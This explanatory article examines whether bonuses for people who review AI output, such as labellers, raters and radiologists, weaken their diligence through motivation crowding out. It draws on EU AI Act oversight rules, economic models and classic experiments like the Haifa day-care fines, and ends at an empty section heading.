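# Does paying people to review AI output weaken their own diligence?

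## Reviewing AI output, ways of paying for it, and what crowding out means

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often employ reviewers to read its output and accept, correct or reject it. Most reviewers are paid, and employers can tie the pay to answers that match a reference, to correct final results, or to the errors a reviewer catches. Psychologists and economists have found that pay sometimes weakens people's wish to do a task well for its own sake, an effect they call crowding out. If this effect extends to the review of AI output, a bonus meant to make reviewers more careful could make them less careful. Paid reviewers also miss errors for other reasons, which need different remedies. A larger bonus helps when the old one was too small to be worth the effort, but it may not help a reviewer who is tired.

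### What reviewers do

In data labelling, an AI model proposes a label, such as a box around a pedestrian in a street photo, and a human annotator confirms or fixes it. The reviewed labels are then used in a statistical estimate or to train another model. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study how to pay annotators for this work and list image annotation, video tracking and text review among its uses.

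Other reviewers score or rank one or more of a language model's answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model further on these ratings. Often there is no answer key. If a reviewer misses a false statement in a confident answer and scores it highly, training pushes the model towards more answers of that kind.

People also review AI output while a system is in use, just before the output affects somebody. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist looks at the marks and the images and can override the program. Review is harder with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks in many steps, because a plausible result can hide a bad step. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes people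 setting limits before an agent starts, watching it work, and reconstructing afterwards what it did.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the firms that build high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Point 4(b) of the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, adds that overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on AI output automatically or too much. It does not mention reviewers' pay or motivation. Neither does the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, objects that the Act ignores overseers' skills, attention and motivation. The objection holds for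 motivation but not for skills, which Article 26 covers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias has motivational and organisational causes that the deployer controls, yet the explicit duty to enable awareness of it falls on the provider. By contrast, PANELFIT's *Introducing safeguards and minimizing risks*, which is data-protection guidance, recommends giving reviewers incentives, as well as authority and support, to override an AI tool. The Act's rules for high-risk uses in areas such as education and asylum will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by a Slovenian regulator.

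### Misses, false alarms and a running example

A miss is a wrong output that the reviewer accepts as correct. A false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer flags as wrong. Both counts matter because a reviewer could avoid every miss by rejecting everything without checking it. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use signal detection theory, the study of how people tell signals from noise, to separate two quantities that affect these counts. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is how readily they report an error on given evidence. Pay can shift response bias without changing how carefully people review. For example, reviewers offered money for flagged errors may flag more outputs on the same evidence. A rise in caught errors is therefore a sign of greater diligence only if false alarms have not also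 risen.

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 outputs with an error rate (p) of 2%, so 20 are wrong and 980 are right. A careful check takes time and concentration that the reviewer values at 10 cents, and it catches 90% of errors. A glance takes no effort and catches none. For simplicity, neither produces false alarms, and the reviewer corrects every error they catch.

A reviewer who glances at everything passes on all 20 errors, and 98% of the final results are still correct. Checking everything carefully costs $100 of effort, catches 18 of the errors and misses 2. Yin and colleagues give the general formula. If the AI's error rate is p and a reviewer catches a share q of its errors, the share of correct final results is 1 − p(1 − q). Here that is 1 − 0.02 × 0.1, or 99.8%, so $100 of effort raises accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The careful reviewer also reads 49 correct outputs for every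 wrong one, with no sign of which is which. This sustained, careful checking for rare, unannounced errors is called vigilance.

The assumption about false alarms is generous. If careful checking wrongly flagged even 1% of the correct outputs, the reviewer would raise about 10 false alarms alongside the 18 catches.

### Three ways to pay

Agreement pay rises when a reviewer's answer matches another answer, and its effect depends on whose answer that is. Few contracts would openly pay reviewers for agreeing with the AI, but Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of its outputs, which is nearly the same thing. Reviewers can also be paid for matching other reviewers who saw the same item, a common check when nobody knows the right answer. Or they can be paid for matching a reference answer that the employer trusts, usually on a small set of test items known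 as gold questions. If the reference is right, agreeing with it is the same as being accurate on those items.

Accuracy pay is a payment for each correct final result, whether or not the AI made a mistake. In the running example, the reviewer who only glances at the output collects 980 payments and the careful reviewer collects 998.

An error bounty is a payment for each AI error that a reviewer catches. The reviewer who only glances at the outputs now earns nothing, and the careful one earns 18 bounties. But someone has to confirm that each flagged output was wrong, which can be slow or impossible. Employers can avoid this problem by using planted errors, which are known mistakes placed among the outputs to test or reward checking. Yin and colleagues call them sentinel tasks.

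Any of these rules can be added to a flat wage. Hardly anybody reviews AI output for free, so the "unpaid level" of care below means the care reviewers take when no reward depends on their performance.

### Intrinsic motivation and crowding out

Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do a task, or to do it well, for its own sake or from a sense of duty. Crowding out occurs when a reward, a fine or another form of control reduces that motivation.

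For example, a retired teacher might spend an hour each month proofreading a neighbourhood newsletter, and would be embarrassed by a typo in print. The editor then starts paying 10 cents for every typo found, which gives the teacher a reason to look harder. Economists call this the price effect, the extra effort a reward produces when intrinsic motivation stays the same. But the payment may also make the favour feel like a badly paid job and so reduce the teacher's intrinsic motivation, which is crowding out. If the teacher now spends forty minutes, crowding out has outweighed the price effect. At seventy minutes, the price effect is larger, but some crowding out may still have occurred. It would show if the editor stopped paying and the teacher settled at forty minutes rather than the original hour.

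How much of this applies to AI review depends on how much intrinsic motivation reviewers have. Duty probably matters more than enjoyment. A radiologist may check a scan closely because a mistake could harm a patient. An anonymous annotator paid per item may feel little such duty, which would leave little for a bonus to crowd out. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) treats "fitting intentions" as necessary for effective oversight, meaning that the overseer is committed to reducing the system's risks. The idea comes from Sterz and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). However, Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, argues that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

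### Other reasons why a paid reviewer may check less

The reward may be too small for the effort. With accuracy pay of 10 cents per correct result, a careful check in the running example raises the reviewer's expected pay by 0.02 × 0.9 × 10 cents, or 0.18 cents, but takes effort the reviewer values at 10 cents. A reviewer who weighs only money against effort will only glance at the output. The gap widens as AI improves, because halving the error rate also halves this gain.

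Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar result for a person who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the task alone. If a correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving takes effort worth λ, a rational person accepts whenever the AI's chance of being right is at least the person's own chance minus λ/(γ + β). If the effort is worth 10 cents and the payoffs for a correct and a wrong answer differ by 50 cents, that margin is 20 percentage points. Someone who would be right 90% of the time alone would then accept an answer from an AI that is right 75% of the time. This is overreliance, which means accepting AI output when the reviewer's own judgment would have been better, and it arises here with full information and no change in motivation.

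Reviewers may also put their effort into the wrong task because that task earns the reward. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent debt notices. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but many processed them without proper review, which EDPS links to performance targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. Holstein and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in an image classification experiment, where a fixed bonus for correct answers reached without the AI led participants to pursue the bonus at the expense of performance.

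Reviewers also become less attentive over time. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, and this is true regardless of pay.

Finally, the AI's advice can make effort seem needless. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters judged résumés with AI help. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and critical. This problem differs from too small a reward, because the reviewer may be willing to check but believe there is nothing to find. AI may even lower intrinsic motivation by itself. Holstein and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which collaboration with AI often improved performance but also undermined workers' intrinsic motivation. A fair test of pay therefore has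 to give every group the same AI.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if an employer offered a bonus to randomly chosen reviewers and later withdrew it. All comparisons are with reviewers who never had the bonus.

| Why reviewers check less | Errors caught while the bonus runs | Errors caught after it ends | What should bring checking back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Fewer, unless the price effect makes up the loss | Fewer | A reward large enough to outweigh the lost motivation |
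| Reward too small | About the same | About the same | A larger reward, or more frequent errors |
| Reward for the wrong act | Fewer, while the rewarded act increases | About the same | The same money for careful checking |
| Tired attention | A similar decline over time in both groups | A similar decline in both groups | Rest or shorter sessions |
| Effort seems needless | Equally few in both groups | Equally few in both groups | Evidence of the AI's true error rate |

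If reviewers catch fewer errors than they would without a bonus, either while the bonus runs or after it ends, that is evidence of crowding out. Suppose reviewers on a flat wage carefully check half the outputs from a sense of duty, and so catch 9 of the 20 errors. The employer then adds a small bonus for each error caught, and they catch only 6. A price effect can only increase the number caught, so if the bonus were merely too small, they would still have caught 9. Or suppose they catch 12 with the bonus and 6 once it stops, while reviewers who never had it still catch 9. Then the bonus probably crowded out some motivation from the start, and the price effect concealed it.

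Neither observation is enough on its own to show crowding out. A drop below the unpaid level while the bonus is being paid is evidence only if the bonus rewards careful checking. Paying reviewers for agreeing with the AI's answer can produce the same drop even when their intrinsic motivation is intact, since a reviewer who catches 18 errors gives up 18 payments. A drop after the bonus ends doesn't have that problem, because the misdirected reward is gone, but people who have just lost income may hold back effort out of disappointment. An employer can reduce that risk by announcing at the start when the bonus will stop, and can then check whether the shortfall lasts.

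## How pay can weaken the wish to do a task well

*Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) combines the price effect and crowding out in one formula, which shows when a bonus lowers effort overall. There are several competing explanations for why motivation would fall. Psychologists and economists developed them largely separately, from premises that the survey *Theory and evidence in psychology and economics about motivation crowding out* calls difficult to reconcile. The explanations differ on whether the harm appears while the bonus is in place or only afterwards, and each allows for cases in which pay does no harm or even strengthens motivation.

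### The price effect and the crowding effect

Frey and Jegen consider a person who chooses a level of performance P, such as the number of outputs to check carefully. Performance brings benefits B, including the satisfaction of doing the job well, and costs C, such as effort. An employer sets an outside intervention E, which can be a reward, a fine or a command. The person raises P until one more unit would add as much cost as benefit. When E rises a little, this best level, P*, changes by

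dP*/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP)

- C_PE is the change in the cost of one more unit of performance when E rises. Frey and Jegen treat a reward as a reduction in this cost, so the term is negative when the reward works as economists expect. This is the price effect.
- B_PE is the change in the benefit of one more unit of performance when E rises. It is negative if the intervention crowds out intrinsic motivation and positive if it strengthens it, which they call crowding in.
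- C_PP is how fast the cost of each further unit grows, and B_PP is how fast the benefit of each further unit changes. Further units cost more and more (C_PP is positive) and bring less and less benefit (B_PP is negative), so the bottom of the fraction is always positive. It affects the size of the response but not its direction.

Suppose the denominator is 10 and the price effect of a bonus, C_PE, is −3. With no crowding out (B_PE = 0), performance rises by 0.3 for each unit of bonus. If B_PE is −2, it rises by only 0.1, a third as much. If B_PE is −5, it falls by 0.2.

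The formula takes B_PE as given. Frey and Jegen draw on psychology to explain its cause. They say people lose motivation when they experience an intervention as controlling and gain it when they experience it as supportive.

### Rewards that feel like control

That distinction comes from cognitive evaluation theory, which the psychologist Edward Deci set out in 1975 and developed with Richard Ryan. The theory holds that intrinsic motivation rests on the need to feel competent and the need to feel that one's actions are one's own choice. *Cognitive Evaluation Theory* (Boal and Cummings, 1981) quotes Deci's three original propositions. One is that a reward can move the "perceived locus of causality", where people locate the reason for their behaviour, from inside themselves to outside. Someone who used to solve puzzles for fun comes to think that they do it for the money. Another is that motivation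 rises and falls with feelings of competence and self-determination. The third is that every reward has a controlling aspect and an informational aspect, and the more noticeable one determines whether the reward mainly shifts the perceived reason for the behaviour or changes those feelings.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, predict how a reward will affect motivation from what the reward depends on. An unexpected reward, or one that does not require doing the task, should leave motivation unchanged. Pay for working on a task or finishing it should lower motivation, because it controls behaviour and usually gives people little information about their skill. Pay for reaching a standard controls people even more, but it can also show them that they did excellent work, which offsets some of the loss. Praise normally raises motivation,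 unless the person giving it is clearly using it to control someone.

Paying reviewers to match the AI's answer is close to purely controlling. It rewards them for setting aside their own judgment, and a match doesn't prove skill, since the reviewer and the AI may both be wrong. Matching other reviewers is slightly better evidence of skill. On gold questions with a reliable answer key, a match shows that the reviewer was right, so paying for these matches could support motivation if the employer tells reviewers their results.

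An error bounty gives the reviewer more striking feedback, because it shows that they caught a mistake the AI made. But this feedback is rare. In the running example, a careful reviewer earns 18 bounties from 1,000 checks and gets no feedback on the other 982. A reviewer who tries hard and finds little may even conclude that they are bad at the job.

Landry (2019) argues that the effect of a monetary reward depends largely on how it is presented and what it means to people. An employer could describe the same bounty as recognition of skilled work or as a way to make reviewers do what they are told.

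Deci and colleagues restrict this theory to tasks that people find at least moderately interesting, and reviewers who read 49 correct outputs for every wrong one may not find that work interesting. Ryan and Deci note that people can still do an uninteresting task willingly if they adopt its goal as their own. A radiologist who checks scans out of duty is an example, but Deci's original theory is about interest. It seems plausible that control could weaken a sense of duty too, but that is an extension of the theory.

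The other difficulty is in applying the theory to ordinary jobs. Boal and Cummings report Guzzo's argument that performance pay harms motivation only under four conditions: the reward is noticeable, it is large enough to look like the reason for working, it creates no expectation of similar rewards in future, and people do not see it as a symbol of success. Guzzo thought these conditions were too restrictive for the theory to be useful at work. A standing bonus for reviewers would not meet the third condition, because they would expect to receive it again. Deci concluded instead that organisations should use pay to attract people, and better job design and a say in decisions to motivate them.

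### Bonuses as bad news

Deci focuses on how a reward feels to the worker. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2003) instead assume that the worker considers why the employer is offering it. In their model, the employer knows how much effort a task takes, but the worker has only a rough idea. Effort leads to success with probability θ, and success gives the worker a personal benefit V, such as satisfaction, plus any bonus b. The worker makes the effort if θ(V + b) is at least the expected cost of that effort.

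If the employer and the worker both knew how unpleasant a task was, a bonus could only help. But if only the employer knows, the employer will offer more money for an unpleasant task, for fear that the worker will not bother otherwise. A worker who understands this treats a large bonus as a sign that the task is unpleasant. Bénabou and Tirole call this the trust effect, because the offer depends on how far the employer trusts the worker to be motivated without it. The same applies if the employer knows more about the worker's ability than the worker does.

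In an invented example, a reviewer gets 12 cents' worth of satisfaction from a careful check and expects it to take 10 cents' worth of effort, so they check. The employer then offers 5 cents per check, and the reviewer infers that the work must be more tiring than it looked, perhaps 14 cents' worth. They still check, because satisfaction and pay together come to 17 cents, but the 5-cent payment has raised the margin by only 1 cent, from 2 to 3. When the payment ends, the reviewer stops checking because they now expect the effort to outweigh the satisfaction by 2 cents.

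In the model's equilibrium, a larger bonus always makes effort more likely while it is on offer, because no employer would pay it if a smaller one produced as much effort. So on this account, reviewers check less only after the bonus ends, whereas a bonus that backfires is usually thought to do so at once.

Bénabou and Tirole describe one way the harm could be immediate. If people can tell when their employer is able to monitor them, a threatened punishment improves their behaviour only on those occasions. At other times, its only effect is the bad news it conveys. The same reasoning would apply to reviewers who learn to recognise gold questions. They would answer those carefully and might review ordinary outputs less carefully than before.

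Comparisons between existing teams may also be misleading. In the model, employers offer the largest bonuses where they expect the least effort, so teams with bonuses may check less than teams without them even if every bonus raised effort.

In this model, a bonus lowers motivation only if the employer knows something the worker does not, and is more inclined to offer a bonus when the news is bad. Bénabou and Tirole think the first condition holds less often at work than at school, because employers commonly offer the same contract to everyone with the same job description. An experienced reviewer already knows how tedious checking is, so a standard bonus would reveal little about that. The employer may still know much more about how often the AI fails and what happens after a missed error. The second condition can also fail, as in their example of a manager who receives performance pay along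 with the leadership of a new project, which is a sign of trust. An unpromised bonus given after the work is done can also be good news, because it shows that somebody valued the work.

Reviewers could therefore see an error bounty as a sign of distrust if they think the employer introduced it because of careless reviewing, or as a sign that catching errors matters if they think the employer pays bounties where missed errors do the most harm. When the hidden fact is how much success is worth to the worker, Bénabou and Tirole's result holds only if that value is unrelated to what success is worth to the employer. In AI review, the two values probably rise together. An error that could injure a patient matters to both the hospital and the radiologist, so a large bounty might increase the radiologist's sense of duty.

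Reviewers who are paid to match the AI may conclude that their judgment counts for little, because an employer has most reason to offer such pay when reviewers' corrections are worse than the AI's answers or when speed matters more than accuracy. Paying them to match gold answers is less discouraging, though they may take it as a sign that the employer suspects carelessness.

### Pay that blurs the credit

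Three years later, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole modeled how pay affects what people reveal about themselves when they help others. In this model, people are motivated by concern for the cause, desire for money, and concern for their image. They want to look public-spirited and not greedy. Observers can be fairly sure that someone who does a good deed for free cares about the cause. Pay makes the deed earn less credit, because observers cannot tell how much of it was done for the money.

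The model gives a formula for this loss of credit. If public spirit and desire for money are unrelated, observers give a good deed a weight of 1/(1 + y²σ_y²/σ_a²) as evidence of public spirit. Here y is the reward rate, and σ_a and σ_y measure how much people differ in public spirit and in desire for money. If the two spreads are equal, a reward rate of 1 halves the weight, and a rate of 2 cuts it to a fifth, which weakens the wish to earn credit.

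Whether rewards reduce total effort depends on how much people care about their image. Bénabou and Tirole plot a case in which people care a great deal about looking public-spirited and not at all about looking greedy. The average contribution is 48 units without a reward, 49 at a reward rate of 1, 41 at 5, 43 at 10 and 53 at 15, so rewards in a middle range reduce contributions. If people also worry enough about looking greedy, even the smallest reward can lower effort. If they care little about their image, rewards raise effort at every rate.

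Bénabou and Tirole's model also works for self-image, so it can apply to reviewers even though hardly anybody sees how closely they read. People remember what they did better than why they did it, and later judge their own character from their actions. A reviewer who catches errors for a flat wage can look back on this as conscientiousness. An error bounty makes that less clear, because the reviewer might have done it for the money. The effect should be largest for professionals who take pride in their care.

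When reviewers are paid for agreeing with the AI, one who corrects it gives up a payment, which is good evidence that the correction was not made out of greed. The wish not to look greedy therefore encourages reviewers to catch errors, even though the pay rewards letting them pass. If pay instead depends on matching a gold answer, careful work also earns more, so observers can again doubt whether a reviewer was careful for reasons other than money.

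### Pay as a cue about how to behave

*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) surveys 50 experiments and describes another mechanism, moral disengagement. A reward can make a situation seem like a market, where people expect each other to pursue their own interests. This can happen even if the person infers nothing about the employer's motives. A reviewer who used to ask whether an answer was right may start asking whether another minute of checking is worth the money.

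Either kind of pay could weaken reviewers' wish to do the task well. Agreement pay seems more likely to, because it gives them a target that can differ from the truth. An error bounty rewards finding errors, which a conscientious reviewer is already trying to do, so it might instead remind people why the work matters. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this opposite response moral engagement. About three in ten of the experiments in their survey show some form of crowding in, where incentives strengthen people's existing motivation.

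They also separate temporary from lasting changes in motivation. In a temporary change, the reward acts as a cue, and people return to their earlier behaviour when it is removed. In a lasting change, people learn new habits or values, which remain after the reward ends. So if motivation fully recovers after a bonus is withdrawn, that does not rule out crowding out, because the bonus may have weakened motivation only while it was being paid.

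### Fixed losses and losses that grow with the reward

How much damage a bonus does may depend on its size or only on its existence. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call a loss that any reward sets off, however small, categorical crowding out. A loss that grows with the reward is marginal crowding out. The plainer names "fixed" and "size-dependent" will do here. In their model, the non-monetary motive to make an effort is

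v(s) = λ₀(1 + λ_c + sλ_m) when s is above zero, and λ₀ when there is no reward.

The reward per unit of effort is s, and λ₀ is the person's motivation without it. The reward changes that motivation through a fixed effect, λ_c, and an effect that depends on the reward's size, λ_m. Both are negative when the reward weakens motivation (crowding out), and either can be positive when it strengthens motivation (crowding in). The total incentive to make an effort, which includes the reward itself, changes by s(1 + λ₀λ_m) + λ₀λ_c.

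This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the effort costs used earlier. A reviewer on a flat wage carefully checks half of 1,000 outputs. The employer then offers a bonus for each careful check. Offering any bonus lowers the share of outputs carefully checked by a fixed 0.2. Each cent of the bonus raises that share by 0.03 through the price effect and lowers it by 0.01 through size-dependent crowding out, a net gain of 0.02. A bonus of b cents therefore changes the share by −0.2 + 0.02b.

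| Bonus per careful check | Share checked | Errors caught, out of 20 | Share checked if nothing were crowded out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 9.0 | 50% |
| 1 cent | 32% | 5.8 | 53% |
| 5 cents | 40% | 7.2 | 65% |
| 10 cents | 50% | 9.0 | 80% |
| 15 cents | 60% | 10.8 | 95% |

Bonuses below 10 cents lower effort, and larger ones raise it. At 15 cents, the employer sees more errors caught than before and might conclude that the bonus did no harm, although the reviewer would have checked 95% of the outputs if their motivation had stayed intact. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes warn against this conclusion. Detecting crowding out requires comparing the result with what the bonus would have achieved if it hadn't reduced motivation.

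In the general model, the break-even reward is −λ₀λ_c/(1 + λ₀λ_m). It rises with λ₀, so the people who care most need the largest bonus before it helps. If λ₀λ_m is below −1, no bonus helps, because each extra cent removes more motivation than it adds.

Hwang and Bowles (2014), in *Optimal Incentives with State-Dependent Preferences*, show that crowding out can justify larger bonuses when offering a bonus reduces motivation by a fixed amount, regardless of the bonus's size. People then do less at every level of bonus. If extra effort brings diminishing returns, the next unit of effort is worth more to the employer than it would have been without this loss, so the employer has more reason to pay for it.

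The break-even point also depends on how often the bonus pays out. The example assumes that the employer can see and reward each careful check, but an error bounty pays only when a check finds an error. In the example, that happens 1.8% of the time, so a 10-cent bounty adds an average of 0.18 cents per check, as 10-cent accuracy pay did. If the bounty still causes the whole fixed loss, the reviewer checks only about 30% of the outputs. The bounty would have to be about $5.56 to reach the break-even point of 10 cents per check. Pay for matching the AI has no break-even point of this kind, because a larger payment gives reviewers more reason to accept the AI's errors.

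## When pay has backfired, and when it has not

To test for crowding out, psychologists usually pay people for a task they enjoy, stop paying, and record how much of it they then do in their free time. Economists usually compare paid and unpaid people while the payment is still on offer. An employer with a standing bonus for reviewers mostly needs to know what happens while the bonus runs, but most of the experiments come from psychology and measure what happens after payment stops.

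### A dollar per puzzle

Around 1970, most psychologists explained behaviour by its external consequences, according to *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019). On that view, rewarding an action makes it more likely. Deci looked for an exception in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). Twenty-four students came to three sessions and arranged the blocks of a puzzle called Soma into given shapes. In the second session, half of them earned a dollar for each shape they completed. During a break in every session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and the students could carry on with the puzzle, read magazines or do nothing.

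Between the first session and the third, the free time that paid students spent on the puzzle fell from 248 seconds to 199, while the unpaid students' time rose from 214 to 242. With so few students, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and Deci concluded only that money "tended" to decrease intrinsic motivation, while praise tended to increase it.

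Deci's experiments soon drew criticism. *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation* (Calder, 1975) discussed methodological problems with them. In the same year, Reiss and Sushinsky objected that giving a reward once shows little about its long-run effects, and that a proper test would repeat the reward many times. Their objection matters for reviewers, who might earn a bonus every week for years. Deci also measured how long students stayed with the puzzle, not how well they solved it.

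### Fines for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when parents came late. At the start of week 5, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents were ten or more minutes late. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, those centres dropped the fine without explanation.

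The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre per week, calculated from the figures for each centre.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, fine in force | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, fine removed | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues describe a common explanation, which is that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy and so made them less reluctant to impose.

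Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't require a change in the parents' sense of duty. The contract had never specified what would happen to parents who were often late, so parents were rarely late in case the centre did something serious, such as excluding their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear. This fits the gradual rise in lateness over three or four weeks, as if parents were testing the limits. It also explains why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, since removing it did not restore the earlier uncertainty.

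The same could happen to reviewers. Someone who fears losing their job over a missed error may check carefully. If the employer then announces a deduction of 5 cents per miss, the reviewer may decide that a miss is minor. Misses would increase, as with crowding out, but for a different reason. A clear statement that repeated misses end the contract might address that cause, while a larger bonus for careful checking would not.

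### Three cents a question

The same two economists also tested small rewards. In Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough* (1998), 160 students at the University of Haifa received 60 shekels (about $17) to take a 50-question test. The experimenters described it as a sort of IQ test and chose questions on which success depended mostly on effort. One group of 40 earned nothing extra for correct answers. The other three groups earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels (about 3, 29 or 86 US cents) per correct answer.

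| Payment per correct answer | Average correct, out of 50 | Students with fewer than 16 correct, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 | 11 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 |

The smallest payment lowered the average by more than five answers, and larger payments raised it above the unpaid level. Raising the payment from 1 shekel to 3 made no further difference. A fixed loss of motivation would produce this pattern, with a break-even payment somewhere between 0.1 and 1 shekel.

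Much of the fall came from students who barely tried. Eight students on the smallest payment got no answers right, compared with four unpaid students. Among students with at least 16 correct answers, the averages were 30.7 on the smallest payment and 33.1 without payment, a gap that could easily be chance. If the number of students below 16 had stayed at six, as in the unpaid group, the average would have fallen by only about two answers. So the tiny payment seems to have lowered the average more by making a few people give up than by making everyone a little lazier. Individual records would make that difference obvious to an employer, but a team's average catch rate would not show it.

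The second experiment used 90 pairs of high-school students who collected charity donations door to door. Unpaid pairs collected the most, averaging 239 shekels, compared with 154 for pairs promised 1% of their collection and 219 for pairs promised 10%.

Both results are less certain than their fame suggests. If payment made no difference, chance would still produce a gap between the unpaid and lowest-paid groups at least as large as the one observed about 9% of the time in the test and 10% of the time in the donation drive. Test scores also varied far more among individuals than between payment groups. Decision Science News quotes a reanalysis in which the largest gap between the median students of any two groups was 13 answers, while the best and worst students within each of the two high-paid groups were 34 answers apart. A later laboratory study, *The Importance of Intrinsic and Extrinsic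 Motivation for Measuring IQ* (2013), found that people spent more time on IQ questions and did better on them when they liked the questions, and also when they earned money for them.

Gneezy and Rustichini think payment changes what people believe they are being paid for. A student who gets 60 shekels and no piece rate can take it as payment for a decent effort. With a piece rate of 3 cents, each answer seems to be paid for separately, and 3 cents is hardly worth the effort. Reviewers on a flat wage are in much the same position, because they can take the wage as payment for careful work until a small bonus makes care seem like a paid extra.

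Employers may not expect a small payment to backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to play the employer in the test, earning 1 shekel for each answer their worker got right. Each could give the worker 0.1 shekels of it or keep it all. Forty-six of them (87%) chose to pay, although workers on that rate did worse than workers paid nothing per answer.

### Control without money

Employers also restrict and monitor people. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave one player, the worker, 120 points and let them decide how many to give up. The other player, the employer, received two points for each point given up. Before the worker decided, the employer could impose a minimum or leave the worker free to choose.

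When the minimum was 10 points, workers gave 17.5 on average if the employer imposed it and 23.0 if the employer did not. With a minimum of 5, the averages were 12.2 and 25.1. With a minimum of 20, the two averages were almost equal. A minimum forces the least generous workers to give more, but many others respond to the distrust by giving less. When the minimum is low, the points gained from the first group don't make up for the points lost from the second.

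Later work suggests the effect is smaller. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants. Control again made some people less generous, but this usually did not outweigh the gain from imposing a minimum. In *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives*, control did less harm when a restriction applied to every worker in advance than when an employer aimed it at one person. A set of gold questions that all reviewers must answer should therefore do less harm than a manager who starts auditing one reviewer's work.

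### What the meta-analyses disagree about

By the 1990s, there were enough experiments on rewards and intrinsic motivation for researchers to pool them, and they disagreed for years about the results. Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, defended their earlier analysis of about 100 studies, in which rewards did harm only under narrow, easily avoided conditions. Eisenberger and Cameron reached the same conclusion in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*. Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 studies, and Deci and colleagues later called Cameron and Pierce's analysis seriously flawed.

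The 1999 meta-analysis measures effects in standard deviations, a unit for how much people differ from each other. The last column of the table converts each effect into the average rewarded person's percentile among unrewarded people, assuming that free-time activity follows a bell curve. With no effect, that would be the 50th percentile.

| Reward | Effect on free-time activity | Average rewarded person's percentile among unrewarded people |
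|---|---|---|
| Praise | +0.33 | 63rd |
| Reward for working on the task | −0.40 | 34th |
| Reward for finishing the task | −0.36 | 36th |
| Reward for performing well | −0.28 | 39th |

Rewards for good performance did the least damage of the three tangible kinds, as cognitive evaluation theory predicts, with an overall effect of −0.28. But in experiments where participants who fell short received less than the full reward, the effect was −0.88, which would put the average rewarded person at the 19th percentile. People who get a partial reward also learn that they did not do very well. Most reviewers on accuracy pay or an error bounty will get less than the maximum, because even a careful reviewer misses some errors.

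The two camps disagreed largely about which studies to combine. Cameron's group included studies of dull tasks, and Deci's group objected that the field had always been about interesting ones. If rewards had an effect of −0.4 on interesting tasks and +0.2 on dull ones, an analyst who pooled equal numbers of each would report −0.1 and might call the harm negligible. In 2001 Cameron, Banko and Pierce analyzed the two kinds of task separately and found harm on interesting tasks when people expected a tangible reward that was only loosely tied to their performance. In *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) argued that the new analysis repeated old errors.

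The dispute matters less for reviewers than it seems to, because both sides accept that rewards do little or no harm to interest in a dull task. The studies are also a poor guide to paid work. About half used children, most used simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing, and the main outcome was what people chose to do after the reward stopped. A reviewer who would never check AI output in their free time could still check it well when paid to.

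### Performance while the pay lasts

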